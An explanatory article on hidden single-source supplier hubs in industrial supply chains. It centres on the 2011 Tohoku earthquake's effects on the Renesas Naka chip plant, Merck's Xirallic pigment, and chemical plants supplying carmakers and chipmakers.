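# Hidden single-source hubs in industrial supply chains

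## What a hidden single-source hub is and why one forms

A hidden single-source hub is a factory or firm, several steps up a supply chain, that many manufacturers depend on and cannot quickly replace, but that most of them have not identified. Many of the best-documented examples come from the car industry. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami struck the Tohoku region of north-eastern Japan, and distant car plants with little or no damage stopped because they lacked parts. Managers then spent weeks finding out which parts would run short and who made them. The problem returned with the chip shortage of 2020–2022 and the dispute over the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia in 2025–2026. Companies, researchers and software developers have tried to map these dependencies, and a good enough map might be very valuable to a company, government or AI system that held it.

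### One part through four tiers

A car contains 30,000 to 40,000 components, according to Sasaki's *Disaster Management and JIT of Automobile Supply Chain*, and many of them reach the carmaker already built into larger assemblies. *Implications of the Tohoku Earthquake for Toyota's coordination mechanism* (Matsuo, 2015) describes how Toyota buys the system that controls fuel injection from the parts maker Denso and other suppliers close to Toyota. Denso is a tier-1 supplier, meaning it sells to the carmaker. A firm that sells to Denso is in tier 2, a firm that sells to that firm is in tier 3, and so on. In a simplified version of this chain, tier 2 assembles circuit boards and tier 3 makes the microcontroller, a small programmable chip that runs one function. A car holds about 50 or more of these chips. Tier 4 makes the chemicals that the chip plant uses, such as hydrogen peroxide. Upstream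 means towards the chemicals, and downstream means towards the car.

Tiers are less clear-cut in real supply chains, where the same company can be in tier 2 for one part and tier 4 for another. Matsuo thinks Renesas, the Japanese company that makes many of these chips, could be as far up as Toyota's fourth or fifth tier, depending on how many firms stand between it and Denso.

A buyer that uses only one supplier for an input has a single source, even if five other firms could make the same thing. A sole source is the only supplier of that input in the world. After a fire or an earthquake, a buyer with a single source can look elsewhere, though switching takes time, while a buyer that depends on a sole source has to wait, redesign the product or teach another firm to make the part. The trade magazine Automotive Logistics reported that in 2011 some of the damaged suppliers were the only makers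 of parts Toyota needed, and that Toyota had to start the technical evaluation of alternatives from scratch. Such evaluation is part of qualification, the testing and approval that a buyer requires before it accepts a part from a new supplier, plant or production line. A second source is another plant or firm that has already qualified.

A hub is a plant or firm on which an unusually large number of downstream producers depend, directly or through others. It is hidden when most of the firms that depend on it have not identified it as a hub. Riken, a Japanese maker of piston rings, was a hub but not a hidden one. It held about half of the Japanese market when an earthquake damaged its Kashiwazaki plant in July 2007, and Japanese car output that month was roughly 100,000 lower than in July 2006. Because Riken was a tier-1 supplier, the carmakers knew at once that it was in trouble and sent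 people to help.

### The pyramid and the diamond

Japanese carmakers generally pictured their supply base as a pyramid. The carmaker buys from a limited number of tier-1 suppliers, each of which buys from several other firms, and the base keeps widening down to raw materials. Sasaki first draws the industry as a row of these pyramids, one for each carmaker and its keiretsu, the group of suppliers affiliated with it. In this picture, a stoppage deep inside one pyramid affects only one group. Sasaki then redraws the industry as a diamond, which widens from the carmaker to several suppliers in tiers 1 and 2 and narrows to one specialised firm further upstream. That firm sells to several groups, so a stoppage at its plant affects almost every carmaker.

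Takahiro Fujimoto, an economist at the University of Tokyo, analysed the weak points of these chains in a discussion paper in 2011, soon after the earthquake. In a later chapter (Fujimoto 2019, in *Conclusion and Practical Implications*), he defines the diamond structure by its critical single-source supplier in the "lower or lowest tier", which in Japanese usage means furthest upstream. Sasaki traces the change of shape to the 1990s. The collapse of Japan's asset bubble and a rise in the yen from 140 to 79 to the dollar pushed carmakers to move production abroad and look beyond their own groups for the best parts. Weaker upstream firms disappeared, and the survivors, which often had a process that few others had mastered, sold to everyone.

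Many buyers missed the change because they were looking at the part of the chain that still had many suppliers. Japanese carmakers had assumed that their supply base spread out like the roots of a tree as it went down, according to a 2012 report in the trade paper *Automotive News*, quoted by Bimpikis, Fearing and Tahbaz-Salehi in *Multi-Sourcing and Miscoordination in Supply Chain Networks*. The base turned out to be "more diamond shaped, with rival suppliers turning to the same subsuppliers".

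Suppose, for illustration, that a carmaker buys the same control unit from two tier-1 suppliers, each supplier gets its chips from one plant, and any such plant has a 2% chance per year of a long stoppage. If the suppliers use separate plants whose stoppages are independent, the chance that both plants stop in the same year is 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04%, or once in 2,500 years on average. If the suppliers share one plant, both run out of chips whenever it stops, which has a 2% chance of happening each year, or once in 50 years on average. The risk is fifty times higher, but the carmaker's purchasing records show two suppliers and two contracts in both cases.

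Assuming that the two separate plants fail independently may also understate the risk. If both are in the same earthquake zone, and a quarter of each plant's 2% annual risk comes from earthquakes that stop both, the chance of losing both in a year is about 0.52%, thirteen times the independent figure. The risk also grows with the number of parts, since one missing part can hold up a car. A carmaker with 100 such inputs, each dependent on a different shared plant, would face at least one long stoppage in about 87% of years. With two independent plants behind every input, the figure would be about 4%.

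The carmaker often cannot fix this alone. *Disruption Risk and Optimal Sourcing in Multi-tier Supply Networks* (Ang, Iancu and Swinney, 2014) models a chain with a manufacturer, tier-1 suppliers and tier-2 suppliers that a disaster can stop. In the version published in 2017, the manufacturer cannot dictate which tier-2 suppliers tier 1 uses and can only influence the choice through its contract terms. When tier-1 suppliers share tier-2 suppliers, the manufacturer does best to rely less on extra stock and extra tier-1 suppliers, and more on getting its suppliers to protect themselves. The manufacturer always prefers less overlap between its tier-1 suppliers' sources, but the tier-1 suppliers may prefer more, although penalties for failing to deliver reduce this conflict. A diamond can therefore form even when every firm in it makes sensible choices for itself.

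### Why hubs form

Scale is the most general cause. Fujimoto describes three circumstances that favour a single supplier. First, a part designed for one customer's product has a small market. Second, expensive special equipment raises the output a production line needs to be efficient, sometimes above total market demand. Third, compact, valuable parts such as electronic components cost so little to ship that a supplier does better to concentrate production in one factory and export from there. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that all carmakers together need a million units of a special part each year and that a production line breaks even at 700,000. One line supplying the whole market would be profitable, but two lines splitting it equally would make 500,000 units each and both lose money, so a potential competitor who does this calculation stays out.

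Know-how can keep competitors out even where the market could support them, though how strongly it does so depends on the process. The design of a stamped or moulded part is largely contained in the die or mould, which workers can move from a damaged press to another. In fine chemicals and chipmaking, engineers have to adjust the process to each piece of equipment, so moving production to another plant means repeating much of that work.

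Saeki (佐伯, 2012), in *東日本大震災からの復興* ("Recovery from the Great East Japan Earthquake"), distinguishes between parts that buyers happen to get from one firm and parts that other firms are unable to make. In 1997 a fire destroyed the lines on which Aisin Seiki, a member of the Toyota group, made a brake valve. Aisin dominated the supply because it was cheap and reliable, but the valve was an ordinary piece of machined metal. More than 200 suppliers took on the work, and Toyota was running normally again within about a week. Customised car chips are hard to replace because few firms sell them and few others could start making them.

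Qualification adds a cost that buyers prefer to pay once. Matsuo reproduces figures from a Denso manager showing that car chips have to last 20 years and work at temperatures from −40°C to 175°C or more, with about one defect per million, against about 200 for consumer electronics. The supplier has to deliver samples three years ahead, compared with one year for consumer products. Buyers customarily certify the production line as well as the chip, so the chipmaker cannot easily change its equipment or recipe afterwards. Software also ties buyers to one chipmaker. Engineers can program two makers' microcontrollers to carry out the same functions, but the chips may respond at different speeds, which in a fuel-injection system requires long and delicate retuning. Matsuo concludes that buyers cannot afford to develop the same function twice. A second plant that makes the same chip is the more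 practical safeguard.

Mergers can remove a source without any buyer changing an order. Hitachi and Mitsubishi Electric combined their chip divisions in 2003 as Renesas Technology, which merged with NEC Electronics in April 2010 to form Renesas Electronics. In Matsuo's judgement, Renesas Technology and NEC Electronics had probably been among the rare companies that could meet the carmakers' quality demands. A customer that had treated them as alternatives now had one supplier. The merged company kept its separate plants, which preserved some physical redundancy. But plants from different parent companies had developed different processes, so moving a chip between them was not trivial. According to estimates in *Japanese Automakers Facing New Challenges in Decade Since Earthquake* (Schreffler, 2021), the number of tier-1 suppliers in Japan may have fallen from 1,000 in 2011 to 900, and the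 number of tier-2 suppliers from 4,000 to 3,500.

A hub can be a reasonable choice. Fujimoto warns customers against forcing suppliers to spread their production when a diamond-shaped supply chain has resulted from sound strategy in a competitive world market, because the whole chain may become less competitive. This argument is fair about costs but less convincing about losses, since the firm that saves money by using a shared plant may not be the one that loses most when the plant stops. In the 2011 case, Toyota's tier-1 suppliers of engine electronics had all turned to the same chip plant, and Toyota could not build cars when that plant stopped.

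### Why buyers do not see them

Dependence on a supplier and the supplier's invisibility are separate weaknesses. In *Balancing supply chain competitiveness and robustness through "virtual dual sourcing"*, Fujimoto and Park (2014) say manufacturers should check for both, as well as for substitutability (whether another producer can make the part) and portability (whether its design and process can move to another plant). Riken's customers knew which hub they depended on, but buyers often don't know the names of suppliers further upstream.

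Hubs stay hidden from carmakers mainly because a carmaker usually has contracts only with its tier 1 suppliers. The supplier database Toyota built after the earthquake came to cover about 13,000 suppliers in Japan, of which only about 400 were in tier 1. The other 97% had no direct contract with Toyota and, as Fujimoto points out, no duty to disclose anything. Many of these firms also hadn't known that their products ended up in Toyotas.

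Toyota was not unusually careless. In January 2011, two months before the earthquake, Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry surveyed how far firms could trace their purchases. Of the 2,851 that answered, 46.7% knew only their direct suppliers and 29.7% knew one tier further, according to figures in Saeki. Another 22.4% had some knowledge beyond the second tier. Only these firms could have spotted a shared plant in tier 3, and probably not all of them, since a firm may know some of its tier-3 suppliers but not others.

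Suppliers do not always disclose their sources when asked. Toyota later asked its direct suppliers in Japan, which then numbered more than 500, where their own parts came from. SCDigest's *Toyota Taking Massive Effort to Reduce Its Supply Chain Risk in Japan* (2012) reports that about half did not want to give full details, for competitive reasons. A customer that knows where its supplier buys can estimate the supplier's costs and press for a lower price, or buy directly from the source. Toyota said it would use its database of the answers only to prepare for and respond to disasters, and never in price negotiations.

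The price of an input is also a poor guide to its importance. A purchasing department that ranks its risks by spending will examine engines closely and mostly ignore an additive worth a few cents per car, although production may need both. According to Matsuo, Fujimoto found in a 2011 paper that the weak links were chips, functional chemicals such as those in tyres and brakes, and very small parts and consumables such as screws and springs. Fujikura Rubber, which had 1,333 employees and made rubber parts for some Toyota models, became well known to the Japanese public only in the weeks after the earthquake. Schreffler reports that Toyota and Honda could not name many of the firms in tiers 4 and 5 that made their chemicals and resins.

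Even a complete list of suppliers can mislead a buyer, because it lists companies, while a fire or an earthquake disrupts particular plants. Toyota's 13,000 suppliers operated some 30,000 sites. A large company with ten factories may make a given part in only one of them, and a buyer reassured by the company's size is then less safe than it thinks. Conversely, one supplier that makes a part at two distant plants offers more protection than two suppliers that subcontract the work to the same plant.

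### Three states of knowledge

Sometimes nobody knows that a hub exists, and these are the cases where a better map of the supply chain helps most. The chemical maker knows its customers, the carmaker knows its suppliers, and the firms in between know the firms they deal with directly, but no one has put this information together. Saeki notes that the management scholar Akira Takeishi warned in 2003, eight years before the earthquake, that two competing tier-1 suppliers might share one tier-2 supplier, which would then become a common bottleneck. The warning was correct, but a buyer could not act on it without learning which supplier and which plant were involved.

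In other cases someone in the chain knows, but the person who could pay for a remedy does not. Matsuo thinks it reasonable to assume that Denso recognised the risk of buying its microcontrollers from Renesas alone, and finds it hard to imagine that nobody at Toyota had noticed. This is an inference, but Matsuo was well placed to make it, having advised Renesas Technology and its predecessor at Hitachi for ten years. If it is right, the information did not get from an engineer or a buyer to somebody with the authority and budget to set up a second source. In that case, contracts that require disclosure, or a supplier willing to speak up, would have helped as much as any new search.

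Sometimes the decision-maker knows about the hub and leaves it in place. After the Aisin fire, Toyota kept a single supplier for the affected parts because it judged that using several would cost too much, and it had just seen how quickly its other suppliers could step in. Toyota already knew who supplied whom, so only a different estimate of the costs or the danger could have changed its decision.

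A plant can be hidden from some of the companies that depend on it but not from others. Its direct buyers may have weighed the risk and accepted it, while the carmakers they supply have never heard of the plant and hold no stock in case it fails.

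## The Renesas microcontroller plant, 2011

The best-documented hub of the 2011 earthquake was a chip plant at Naka, about 70 miles north-east of Tokyo, where Renesas Electronics made microcontrollers for cars. Toyota had spent years spreading its orders for engine electronics, cutting Denso's share from 74.0% in 1992 to 43.6% by 2007, according to figures in Matsuo. The earthquake revealed that Denso and Toyota's other tier-1 suppliers had all been buying the same microcontrollers from Naka. Honda bought its electronics from Denso, Keihin and Hitachi Automotive Systems, which had also been getting the same chips from Naka. Both supply chains were diamond-shaped, with each carmaker buying from several suppliers that all depended on the same plant.

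Renesas made 44% of the world's automotive microcontrollers in 2010, twice the share of its nearest competitor, Freescale. Its Naka plant alone made 20% of the world total, more than any other company except Freescale. These figures imply that nearly half of Renesas's car microcontrollers came from a plant with 15% of the company's capacity. According to Evertiq, Renesas told its customers in March 2011 that Naka made a little under 20% of the company's microcontrollers and system chips. That figure is a share of Renesas's own output for all uses, so it understates the plant's importance to carmakers.

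### Damage and repair

ASIS International's *Planning for Disaster* (2012) reports that Renesas had secured Naka to a Japanese standard for magnitude 8.0 earthquakes, and that this one had a magnitude of 9.0. Five of the company's ten Japanese wafer plants, which make the chips themselves, stopped production. Two weeks later, Naka was the only one of the five not restarting, Renesas reported. Walls and ceilings had collapsed, and people could walk in street shoes into clean rooms that normally have to be free of dust. An unnamed Toyota official quoted in The Truth About Cars' *Inside The Industry* said repair crews had to fix, reinstall and align 1,700 machines and pieces of equipment while aftershocks struck about every two hours.

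Accounts of Renesas's first restart forecast differ. Matsuo writes that on 21 March the company expected to need six months and to restart mass production on 1 September. The Toyota official also remembers September, but Sasaki gives 1 August as the forecast on 21 March. A chip takes about two months and 1,000 process steps to make, so a September restart would have meant no deliveries until November. Renesas publicly promised at the end of March to restart in July, then moved the date to 15 June and later to 1 June. It met the last date, 82 days after the earthquake, and the first new chips left the plant in August.

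Carmakers, electronics companies, equipment makers and builders sent up to 2,500 people a day, who worked around the clock. Sasaki puts the total at 80,000 people, but this is probably a count of person-days, since 2,500 people a day for 32 days comes to 80,000. The Toyota official, a production expert whom the company had called back from retirement, recalls hearing that basic repairs would take two and a half months and telling Renesas's engineers to finish them in ten days. Crews restored the power lines in three days. They also sent 150 chemical pumps back to their makers, who returned them rebuilt ten days later.

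This help saved three months by Matsuo's dates and two by Sasaki's, which start from different forecasts. Some of the apparent saving may come from a first estimate that was too pessimistic, since Renesas made it ten days after the earthquake, while its engineers were still inspecting the building.

### The search for missing parts

Most of Toyota's assembly plants were in the Nagoya and Kyushu regions, far from the damage, but the company closed all its Japanese plants from 14 to 26 March. It did not know which parts it would run out of once it restarted. Toyota could check on suppliers up to tier 2, but in general it kept no record of tier 3 and beyond. It took a week to list 500 parts, from 200 locations, that would be hard to get. According to Reuters' *How Toyota thrives when the chips are down*, these were its priorities among more than 1,200 parts and materials that it thought the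 disaster might affect.

By April 150 parts were still missing, and by May the number had fallen to 30. Toyota's president, Akio Toyoda, said on 11 May that most of those 30 were electronic components, rubber and plastics. Takeshi Uchiyamada, then an executive vice-president, said that in the end "electronics was our biggest problem", according to WardsAuto.

### Why Nissan recovered first

Matsuo compares the number of cars each company built in Japan with the same month of 2010:

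| 2011 | Toyota | Honda | Nissan |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | −62.7% | −62.9% | −52.4% |
| April | −78.4% | −81.0% | −48.7% |
| May | −54.4% | −53.4% | +0.8% |
| June | −15.9% | −50.6% | +1.9% |
| July | −12.5% | −18.5% | +15.3% |
| August | +11.9% | −17.2% | −2.5% |

In April, the worst month for Toyota and Honda, Nissan (2011) reported making 44,193 vehicles in Japan and Honda (2011) only 14,168. Matsuo puts the recovery at two months for Nissan, at least three for Toyota and four for Honda, and suggests that dependence on Naka may explain the difference. Honda fits this explanation well, since about 80% of its cars used Renesas chips, according to Sasaki, and its chip stocks were low when the earthquake struck.

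The explanation is weaker for Nissan, which was also a Renesas customer and sent people to help repair the plant. Without a figure for how many of Nissan's chips came from Naka, nobody can say how much of its lead came from sourcing. The earthquake also hit Nissan hard, damaging six of its own facilities and impairing about 50 of its critical suppliers (Schmidt and Simchi-Levi, *Nissan Motor Company Ltd*, 2013).

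Their case study gives other reasons for the quick recovery. Nissan had rehearsed its response to an earthquake and set up its disaster headquarters within 15 minutes. It gave scarce parts to its most profitable cars, so low-end models went without built-in satellite navigation while the units were short. Parts already on their way to its American plants gave managers up to 20 days to find alternatives. Nissan also moved holidays into April and May so that its factories could work through the summer, when it expected parts to be available again. All of this would have helped with any shortage. However, the account relies heavily on Nissan's annual reports and executives, who had reason to credit their own planning.

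Honda's large production in the United States seems to have given it little protection, although Schmidt and Simchi-Levi also describe the company as partly insulated by it. Honda's output outside Japan was 43.5% lower in April than a year earlier, and still 40.4% lower in July, according to its *Production, Sales and Export Results in July, 2011* (2011). Nissan's fell by only 12.7% in April. Japanese carmakers' overseas factories got about a fifth of their components from Japan, so Honda's factories abroad still depended on Japanese suppliers.

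Sourcing probably explains much of the depth and length of Honda's slump, while Nissan's early recovery may be due as much to how it managed its parts as to its sourcing.

The dates also show how important stocks were. In August, when Naka had only just begun to ship new chips, Toyota was already building more cars than a year earlier. The cars it built from May to July must have used chips from elsewhere. Renesas drew on its stocks, offered some customers a more capable microcontroller in place of the missing one, and moved some production to plants in Singapore and Taiwan, according to Design News' *Renesas Recounts Japan Earthquake Recovery* (2011). But in June its other plants and outside manufacturers were replacing only 10% of Naka's former capacity, by Matsuo's account. Chips already in the supply chain probably covered much of the rest.

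### Why no second plant was ready

Naka's car chips were not technically advanced, but it was hard to get the same parts from anywhere else. The plant made them on an older line than its mobile-phone chips, and they were catalogue products that any customer could order.

To switch to another company's chip, Denso would have had to find one of the few makers that could meet its defect limit, then rewrite and retune the software. A car at the time contained 5 to 10 million lines of code. Making the same Renesas chip in a second plant would have avoided the software problem, but Denso would still have had to certify the new line, and Renesas's plants did not all use the same process. Matsuo cites a suggestion that certification may even have lengthened the recovery in 2011.

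A second production line also has to earn back its cost. Renesas sold about 100,000 different products, compared with 40,000 at foreign chipmakers of similar size, so its sales of any one chip were often too small to support two lines. A line good enough for car chips would make other chips to a higher standard, and at a higher cost, than their buyers needed. Renesas also had little money for spare capacity. It lost $1.35 billion in the year to March 2011, its third large annual loss in a row, while its customers pressed for low prices.

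Matsuo nevertheless thinks Renesas should have prepared a second site for its key chips, and notes that using outside plants was common in the industry. In 2009 Texas Instruments got 55% of its production from foundries, companies that manufacture chips designed by others. Freescale got 23%, STMicroelectronics 20% and Renesas 10–20%. But these shares cover all kinds of chips, and Matsuo notes that foundries did not make automotive microcontrollers at the time, so the comparison is little help in judging whether Renesas could easily have found a second source for its car chips.

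### How hidden was Naka?

Matsuo reasonably doubts that nobody at Toyota or Denso knew about the dependence. Toyota considered car electronics vital and made some of them itself, so it probably had engineers who knew whose chips were on the circuit boards. Renesas was also a large company, and market researchers published its share of the microcontroller market. Anyone at Toyota who looked at those figures could have guessed that several of its suppliers were buying from Renesas.

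Such a person might still have assumed that Renesas's nine other Japanese wafer plants could replace Naka's output, unless they also knew which production lines the customers had certified. In March 2011, Toyota's purchasing staff needed a week to work out which parts were at risk, which also suggests that they did not have this information.

Nissan's managers seem to have had a similar blind spot. After the earthquake, the company's chief financial officer said it would change its purchasing to reduce concentrations of risk beyond tier 1.

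Matsuo acknowledges that his paper lacks Toyota's side. He interviewed two Renesas directors but nobody at Toyota, so he had little direct evidence of what the company knew. Most plausibly, engineers at Denso, and perhaps some at Toyota, knew that particular chips came from Naka, but Toyota's purchasing planners had not worked out that all their suppliers depended on the same plant. In that case, Naka was a known single source for Denso and a hidden hub for the carmakers. Toyota's planners would have learned of this shared dependence from a map of the supply chain, but Denso would have learned much less, and it had no second plant ready either.

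### Why the Aisin remedy did not work for chips

Toyota had some reason to believe it could cope with losing a single source. *The Benefits and Constraints of Temporary Sourcing Diversification in Supply Chain Disruption* (Whitney, Luo and Heller, 2014) reconstructs the 1997 Aisin fire from public records and visits to the company. Aisin supplied about 90% of the brake valves that Toyota bought in Japan and made all of them in one building, which burned down early on Saturday 1 February. The two companies had two or three days of stock. Toyota stopped 20 of its 30 assembly lines on Tuesday and the rest on Wednesday. The first valves from other suppliers arrived on Friday, and by the following Monday all Toyota group plants were back at their earlier output.

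MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Toyota Group and the Aisin Fire* attributes this recovery to the trust and cooperation that had grown up among Toyota's suppliers. Whitney and colleagues put more weight on how easy the part was to machine. The fire had also spared the supply of castings, the other components and the assembly area. Even so, the stand-in suppliers never met more than about 30% of Aisin's needs. Aisin and its group companies machined most of the valves themselves with slower methods.

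The 2007 earthquake at Riken disrupted the same supplier network, but this time the part was harder to replace. Riken and its customers develop a piston ring and its engine together over about three years, and even another piston-ring maker could not supply a working substitute at short notice. Matsuo writes that other Toyota suppliers took over production within a week, as they had for Aisin. But Whitney and colleagues, who visited Riken twice and had the company check their account, found that no other supplier did so. The carmakers repaired Riken's plant instead. About 650 people from its customers and equipment makers arrived within three days, and production restarted a week after the earthquake.

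In Matsuo's view, the Aisin fire had made Toyota confident that it could react quickly, and the Riken recovery confirmed that confidence. But the recovery should have been a warning, because it showed that for some parts the only quick remedy was to repair the original plant. The carmakers could repair Riken's plant in a week because the damage was limited.

The Naka shutdown was harder to resolve than the Riken one. A machine shop cannot take over a thousand-step chip process, and moving production of the chips to another plant would have taken nearly a year, according to The Truth About Cars. Repair was therefore faster, even on the first forecast of six months. The supplier network worked about as well as it had for Riken, but restarting the plant still took almost three months.

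### What Renesas changed

Renesas began to set up second sources during the repairs. For Naka's car chips it chose two of its own plants, Saijo and Tsugaru, and the foundry GlobalFoundries. It picked GlobalFoundries because the foundry had taken over an old Hitachi plant that some Renesas engineers knew. Renesas expected second sources to provide half of Naka's former capacity by October 2011. In June, Renesas (2011) forecast that, with this help, its supply would return to pre-earthquake levels by the end of September.

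Renesas also began telling customers how well it could protect the supply of each product. It could make some chips at another plant and deliver them within three months. For chips designed for one customer, it offered to prepare and qualify the masks, the patterns used to print circuits, at a second plant in advance. It would stockpile chips made with older processes. It also looked for more suppliers of its raw materials and tried to find out who supplied those suppliers, as ASIS International reported.

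Renesas planned to spend 30 billion yen by the end of 2013 to strengthen its ten wafer plants, so that production could restart within one month of a similar earthquake. In October 2011 a Renesas executive had told Design News that the goal was three months. The two targets may be consistent, since making the first chips would take another two months after the restart.

Such plans do not always last. After the 2007 earthquake, Riken planned to spread its piston-ring production over several sites. Whitney and colleagues found that Riken still made all its rings for Japanese customers at and around the original site, although it had reinforced the buildings and placed about a week of stock nearer its customers. Renesas also had to find the money for its plans. In December 2012 a state-backed fund and eight manufacturers, including Toyota, Nissan and Denso, agreed to put 150 billion yen into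 the company, and the fund took 69% of the shares. Production at Naka stopped again in 2021 after a fire.

Until the stronger buildings and second sources were ready, Renesas asked its customers to hold 3.5 to 4.5 months of chip stock. This would have covered most of the gap in 2011, when about 4.7 months passed between the earthquake and the first new shipments from Naka. Renesas thought the usual stock in the supply chain would be enough once it could restart production within a month. The request did not fit easily with Toyota's just-in-time system, in which factories receive parts only as they need them. It also left open whether Renesas, Denso or Toyota should pay for the stock. Matsuo doubts that the three companies would hold the right amount if each decided for itself, and recommends that Toyota manage the stock directly along the whole chain.

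## The pigment, peroxide and resin plants of 2011

The earthquake that stopped the Naka chip plant also stopped several chemical plants that manufacturers around the world depended on. One of them, at Onahama in the city of Iwaki, belonged to the German company Merck KGaA and was the sole source of Xirallic, a pigment that makes car paint glitter. Carmakers suffered far more from the loss of Naka than from the loss of Onahama, even though Naka made only a fifth of the world's car microcontrollers.

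### A pigment that carmakers could leave out

Volkswagen, BMW, Ford, Chrysler, General Motors and Toyota all used Xirallic. Within 17 days of the earthquake, Chrysler had told its dealers to limit orders in ten colours and Ford was building fewer vehicles in "tuxedo black" and three reds, according to CHEManager's *Automakers Face Paint Shortage After Japan Quake* (2011). Ford's dealers could no longer order several pickups and large SUVs in black. Chrysler called its limits a precaution and expected no effect on production. A Toyota spokesman knew of no restrictions at that point, but Just Auto reported in April that Toyota and GM, like Ford, had stopped taking orders in some colours.

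Since Chrysler could list ten colours so quickly, somebody at the company or its paint suppliers must have known which paints contained the pigment. But carmakers may not have known how much depended on one site. Merck kept significant stocks of Xirallic only at the Onahama factory, according to *Pigment maker's lesson from Japan quake* (2013). Tajitsu (2016) reported for Reuters, in *Five years after Japan quake, rewiring of auto supply chain hits limits*, that the plant escaped major damage but nobody could reach its warehouse immediately after the earthquake. The stock that should have covered a stoppage was therefore unavailable.

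At the end of March, Merck did not know when it would be allowed to reopen the plant, which is 57 km south of the damaged Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station. Repairs began on 4 April and production restarted on 8 May, according to the company's announcement, *Merck Resumes Xirallic Production in Japan*. Production stopped for 58 days, with no repair work during the first 24.

Ford looked for other materials with the same shine and asked whether Merck could make the pigment elsewhere. Merck thought moving production would be difficult, and its second production line, in Germany, did not start until 2012. The 2013 article places this line at Gernsheim, while WardsAuto places it at Merck's headquarters in nearby Darmstadt. In 2015, a Japanese government magazine still described Onahama as the only site, but Merck's own statements are better evidence.

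Merck also began to keep several months' stock in Japan, Germany and the United States, which is inexpensive for a powder that customers use in small amounts. When it introduced a new pigment, Meoxal, it again produced it only at Onahama because early sales were too small for two plants, but it kept stock in the same three countries.

Sheffi and Lynn (2014), in *Systemic Supply Chain Risk*, define a systemic disruption as a widespread, sustained shortage of a product with no substitute. In their view, the loss of a few paint colours "can hardly qualify". Buyers who could not get an Audi in shimmering black could still get one in another colour.

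### Materials for making chips

Chipmakers cannot drop a material as easily as carmakers can drop a colour. BT resin (bismaleimide triazine) goes into the small boards that connect a chip to the rest of a device. Mitsubishi Gas Chemical invented it, and eeNews Europe's *BT resin in full production in May, says maker* described the company as "thought to be a near monopoly". That may overstate its position, since Lee and Shen's *Major BT resin producers recovering from Japan earthquake, say IC substrate makers* names Hitachi Chemical as another major producer. The earthquake stopped production at both companies.

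Mitsubishi Gas Chemical's plant in Fukushima prefecture closed on 11 March. The company planned to restore a quarter of its output in early April, starting with material for mobile devices, and full capacity at the beginning of May, according to Evertiq's *MGC starts full production of BT materials in May*. On that schedule, customers would get no new resin for three or four weeks and a reduced supply for another month. Makers of chip boards told Lee and Shen that both producers were recovering faster than expected.

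Stocks probably covered much of the gap. In the 2009 financial year, Japanese electronics manufacturers held materials, part-finished goods and products worth about 27.5 days of sales, while the car industry held 17 days' worth, the least of any major manufacturing sector, according to *The global supply-chain originating from Japan* by Japan's industry ministry, METI. The ministry also judged that the shortage of electronic parts hurt carmakers more than electronics companies. The averages do not show how much BT resin anyone held, but they suggest that a month's stoppage was easier for an electronics company to survive than for a carmaker. Mitsubishi Gas Chemical later set up a second plant in Thailand as part of its plan for keeping production going after a disaster, according to its *Completion of Construction to Expand Production Capacity at Overseas Electronic Materials Manufacturing*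 (2022).

The earthquake also reduced the supply of silicon wafers, the thin discs on which chipmakers build circuits. Shin-Etsu Chemical's Shirakawa plant had 20% of world capacity, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disaster in Japan exposes supply chain flaw*. This is consistent with *Shin-Etsu Chemical* by SEMI, the chip industry's trade association, which puts the combined share of the damaged Shin-Etsu and MEMC wafer factories at 25%. Three weeks after the earthquake, Shin-Etsu still could not say when Shirakawa would restart, and one analyst did not expect it to return to full capacity until October. Analysts thought there were enough 300-millimetre wafers, a large size used for advanced chips, to last through May. Shin-Etsu tried to make more wafers of this size at its other plants, according to CHEManager's *Shin-Etsu Reopens Plant, 2 Wafer Factories Closed*.

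Some customers were at greater risk than others. Intel seldom relied on a single supplier and described itself as in "fairly good shape". Grace Semiconductor, a much smaller chipmaker in Shanghai, bought two-thirds of its wafers from Japan. Analysts expected Shin-Etsu to supply large customers such as Toshiba and the Taiwanese foundry TSMC first, so a small buyer could have run out of wafers while others still had them.

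Chipmakers use very pure hydrogen peroxide to clean and etch wafers. Mitsubishi Gas Chemical was Japan's largest producer of the chemical, and damage at its Kashima plant removed 104,000 tonnes of annual capacity, according to Industrial Info Resources' *South Korea to Increase Exports to Japan* (2011). The company had another peroxide plant at Yokkaichi, in central Japan. South Korean chemical producers were also raising their output to help fill shortages in Japan.

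Kashima's share of the world's chip-grade peroxide is hard to estimate. Years later, SMM's *Nikkei*, relaying a report by the Japanese newspaper of that name, put Mitsubishi Gas Chemical's share of the world market for this ultra-pure grade at about 50%. But by then the company was making it in Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and the United States, so no single accident could have stopped all of those plants. The 104,000 tonnes probably also included ordinary peroxide, which is mostly used to bleach paper and textiles.

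### Kashima, the bottleneck that did not form

The peroxide plant was part of a large port complex at Kashima, 55 miles east of Tokyo, where five-metre waves halted at least ten makers of resins and other chemicals. The largest loss was at Mitsubishi Chemical, a separate company from Mitsubishi Gas Chemical. Its two crackers there, which broke down naphtha from crude oil into ethylene and other basic chemicals, had nearly 10% of Japan's ethylene capacity. Their products went into dozens of car components. Customers found other sources, though WardsAuto reports that analysts had feared plastics, synthetic rubber and coatings would become the worst bottleneck.

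The stoppage was long enough to have justified the fear. WardsAuto reported that it lasted nearly ten weeks, which matches the planned restart of the larger cracker around 20 May. The smaller one was not due to restart until 27 June, more than 15 weeks after the earthquake, according to CHEManager's *Mitsubishi Chem to Delay Naphtha Cracker Maintenance* (2011). Mitsubishi Chemical postponed maintenance on the larger cracker to rebuild its stocks, which it had evidently used to keep customers supplied.

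Ethylene is a bulk chemical, so a plastics maker can generally use another plant's output without redesigning anything. Plants elsewhere in Japan had the remaining nine-tenths of the country's capacity, including Mitsubishi Chemical's own plant at Mizushima, in the west.

Factories inside the complex had fewer options, because even a common chemical can be hard to replace for a factory that gets it from the plant next door. By 5 April, Kuraray had found no serious damage at its Kashima plant but saw no prospect of getting the raw materials for full production (Kuraray, 2011). Shin-Etsu could not restart its plastics plant there until the whole complex was working again (Evertiq, 2011).

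### Why market share was a poor guide

If buyers can use any producer's output, a plant's market share at least shows how much the other producers must make up when it stops. They must raise their output by 11% to replace a plant with 10% of supply, by 25% to replace one with 20%, and by 100% to replace one with half. This is a reasonable way to think about ethylene and, to some extent, wafers.

Market share understated how much some carmakers depended on Naka. The plant made 20% of the world's car microcontrollers, but a carmaker whose engine software ran on one particular Renesas chip could not switch to the other 80% without long retuning and testing. For that carmaker, Naka's share of the usable supply was close to 100%. Merck made all of the world's Xirallic, but that share overstated carmakers' dependence on the pigment, because they could sell cars without it.

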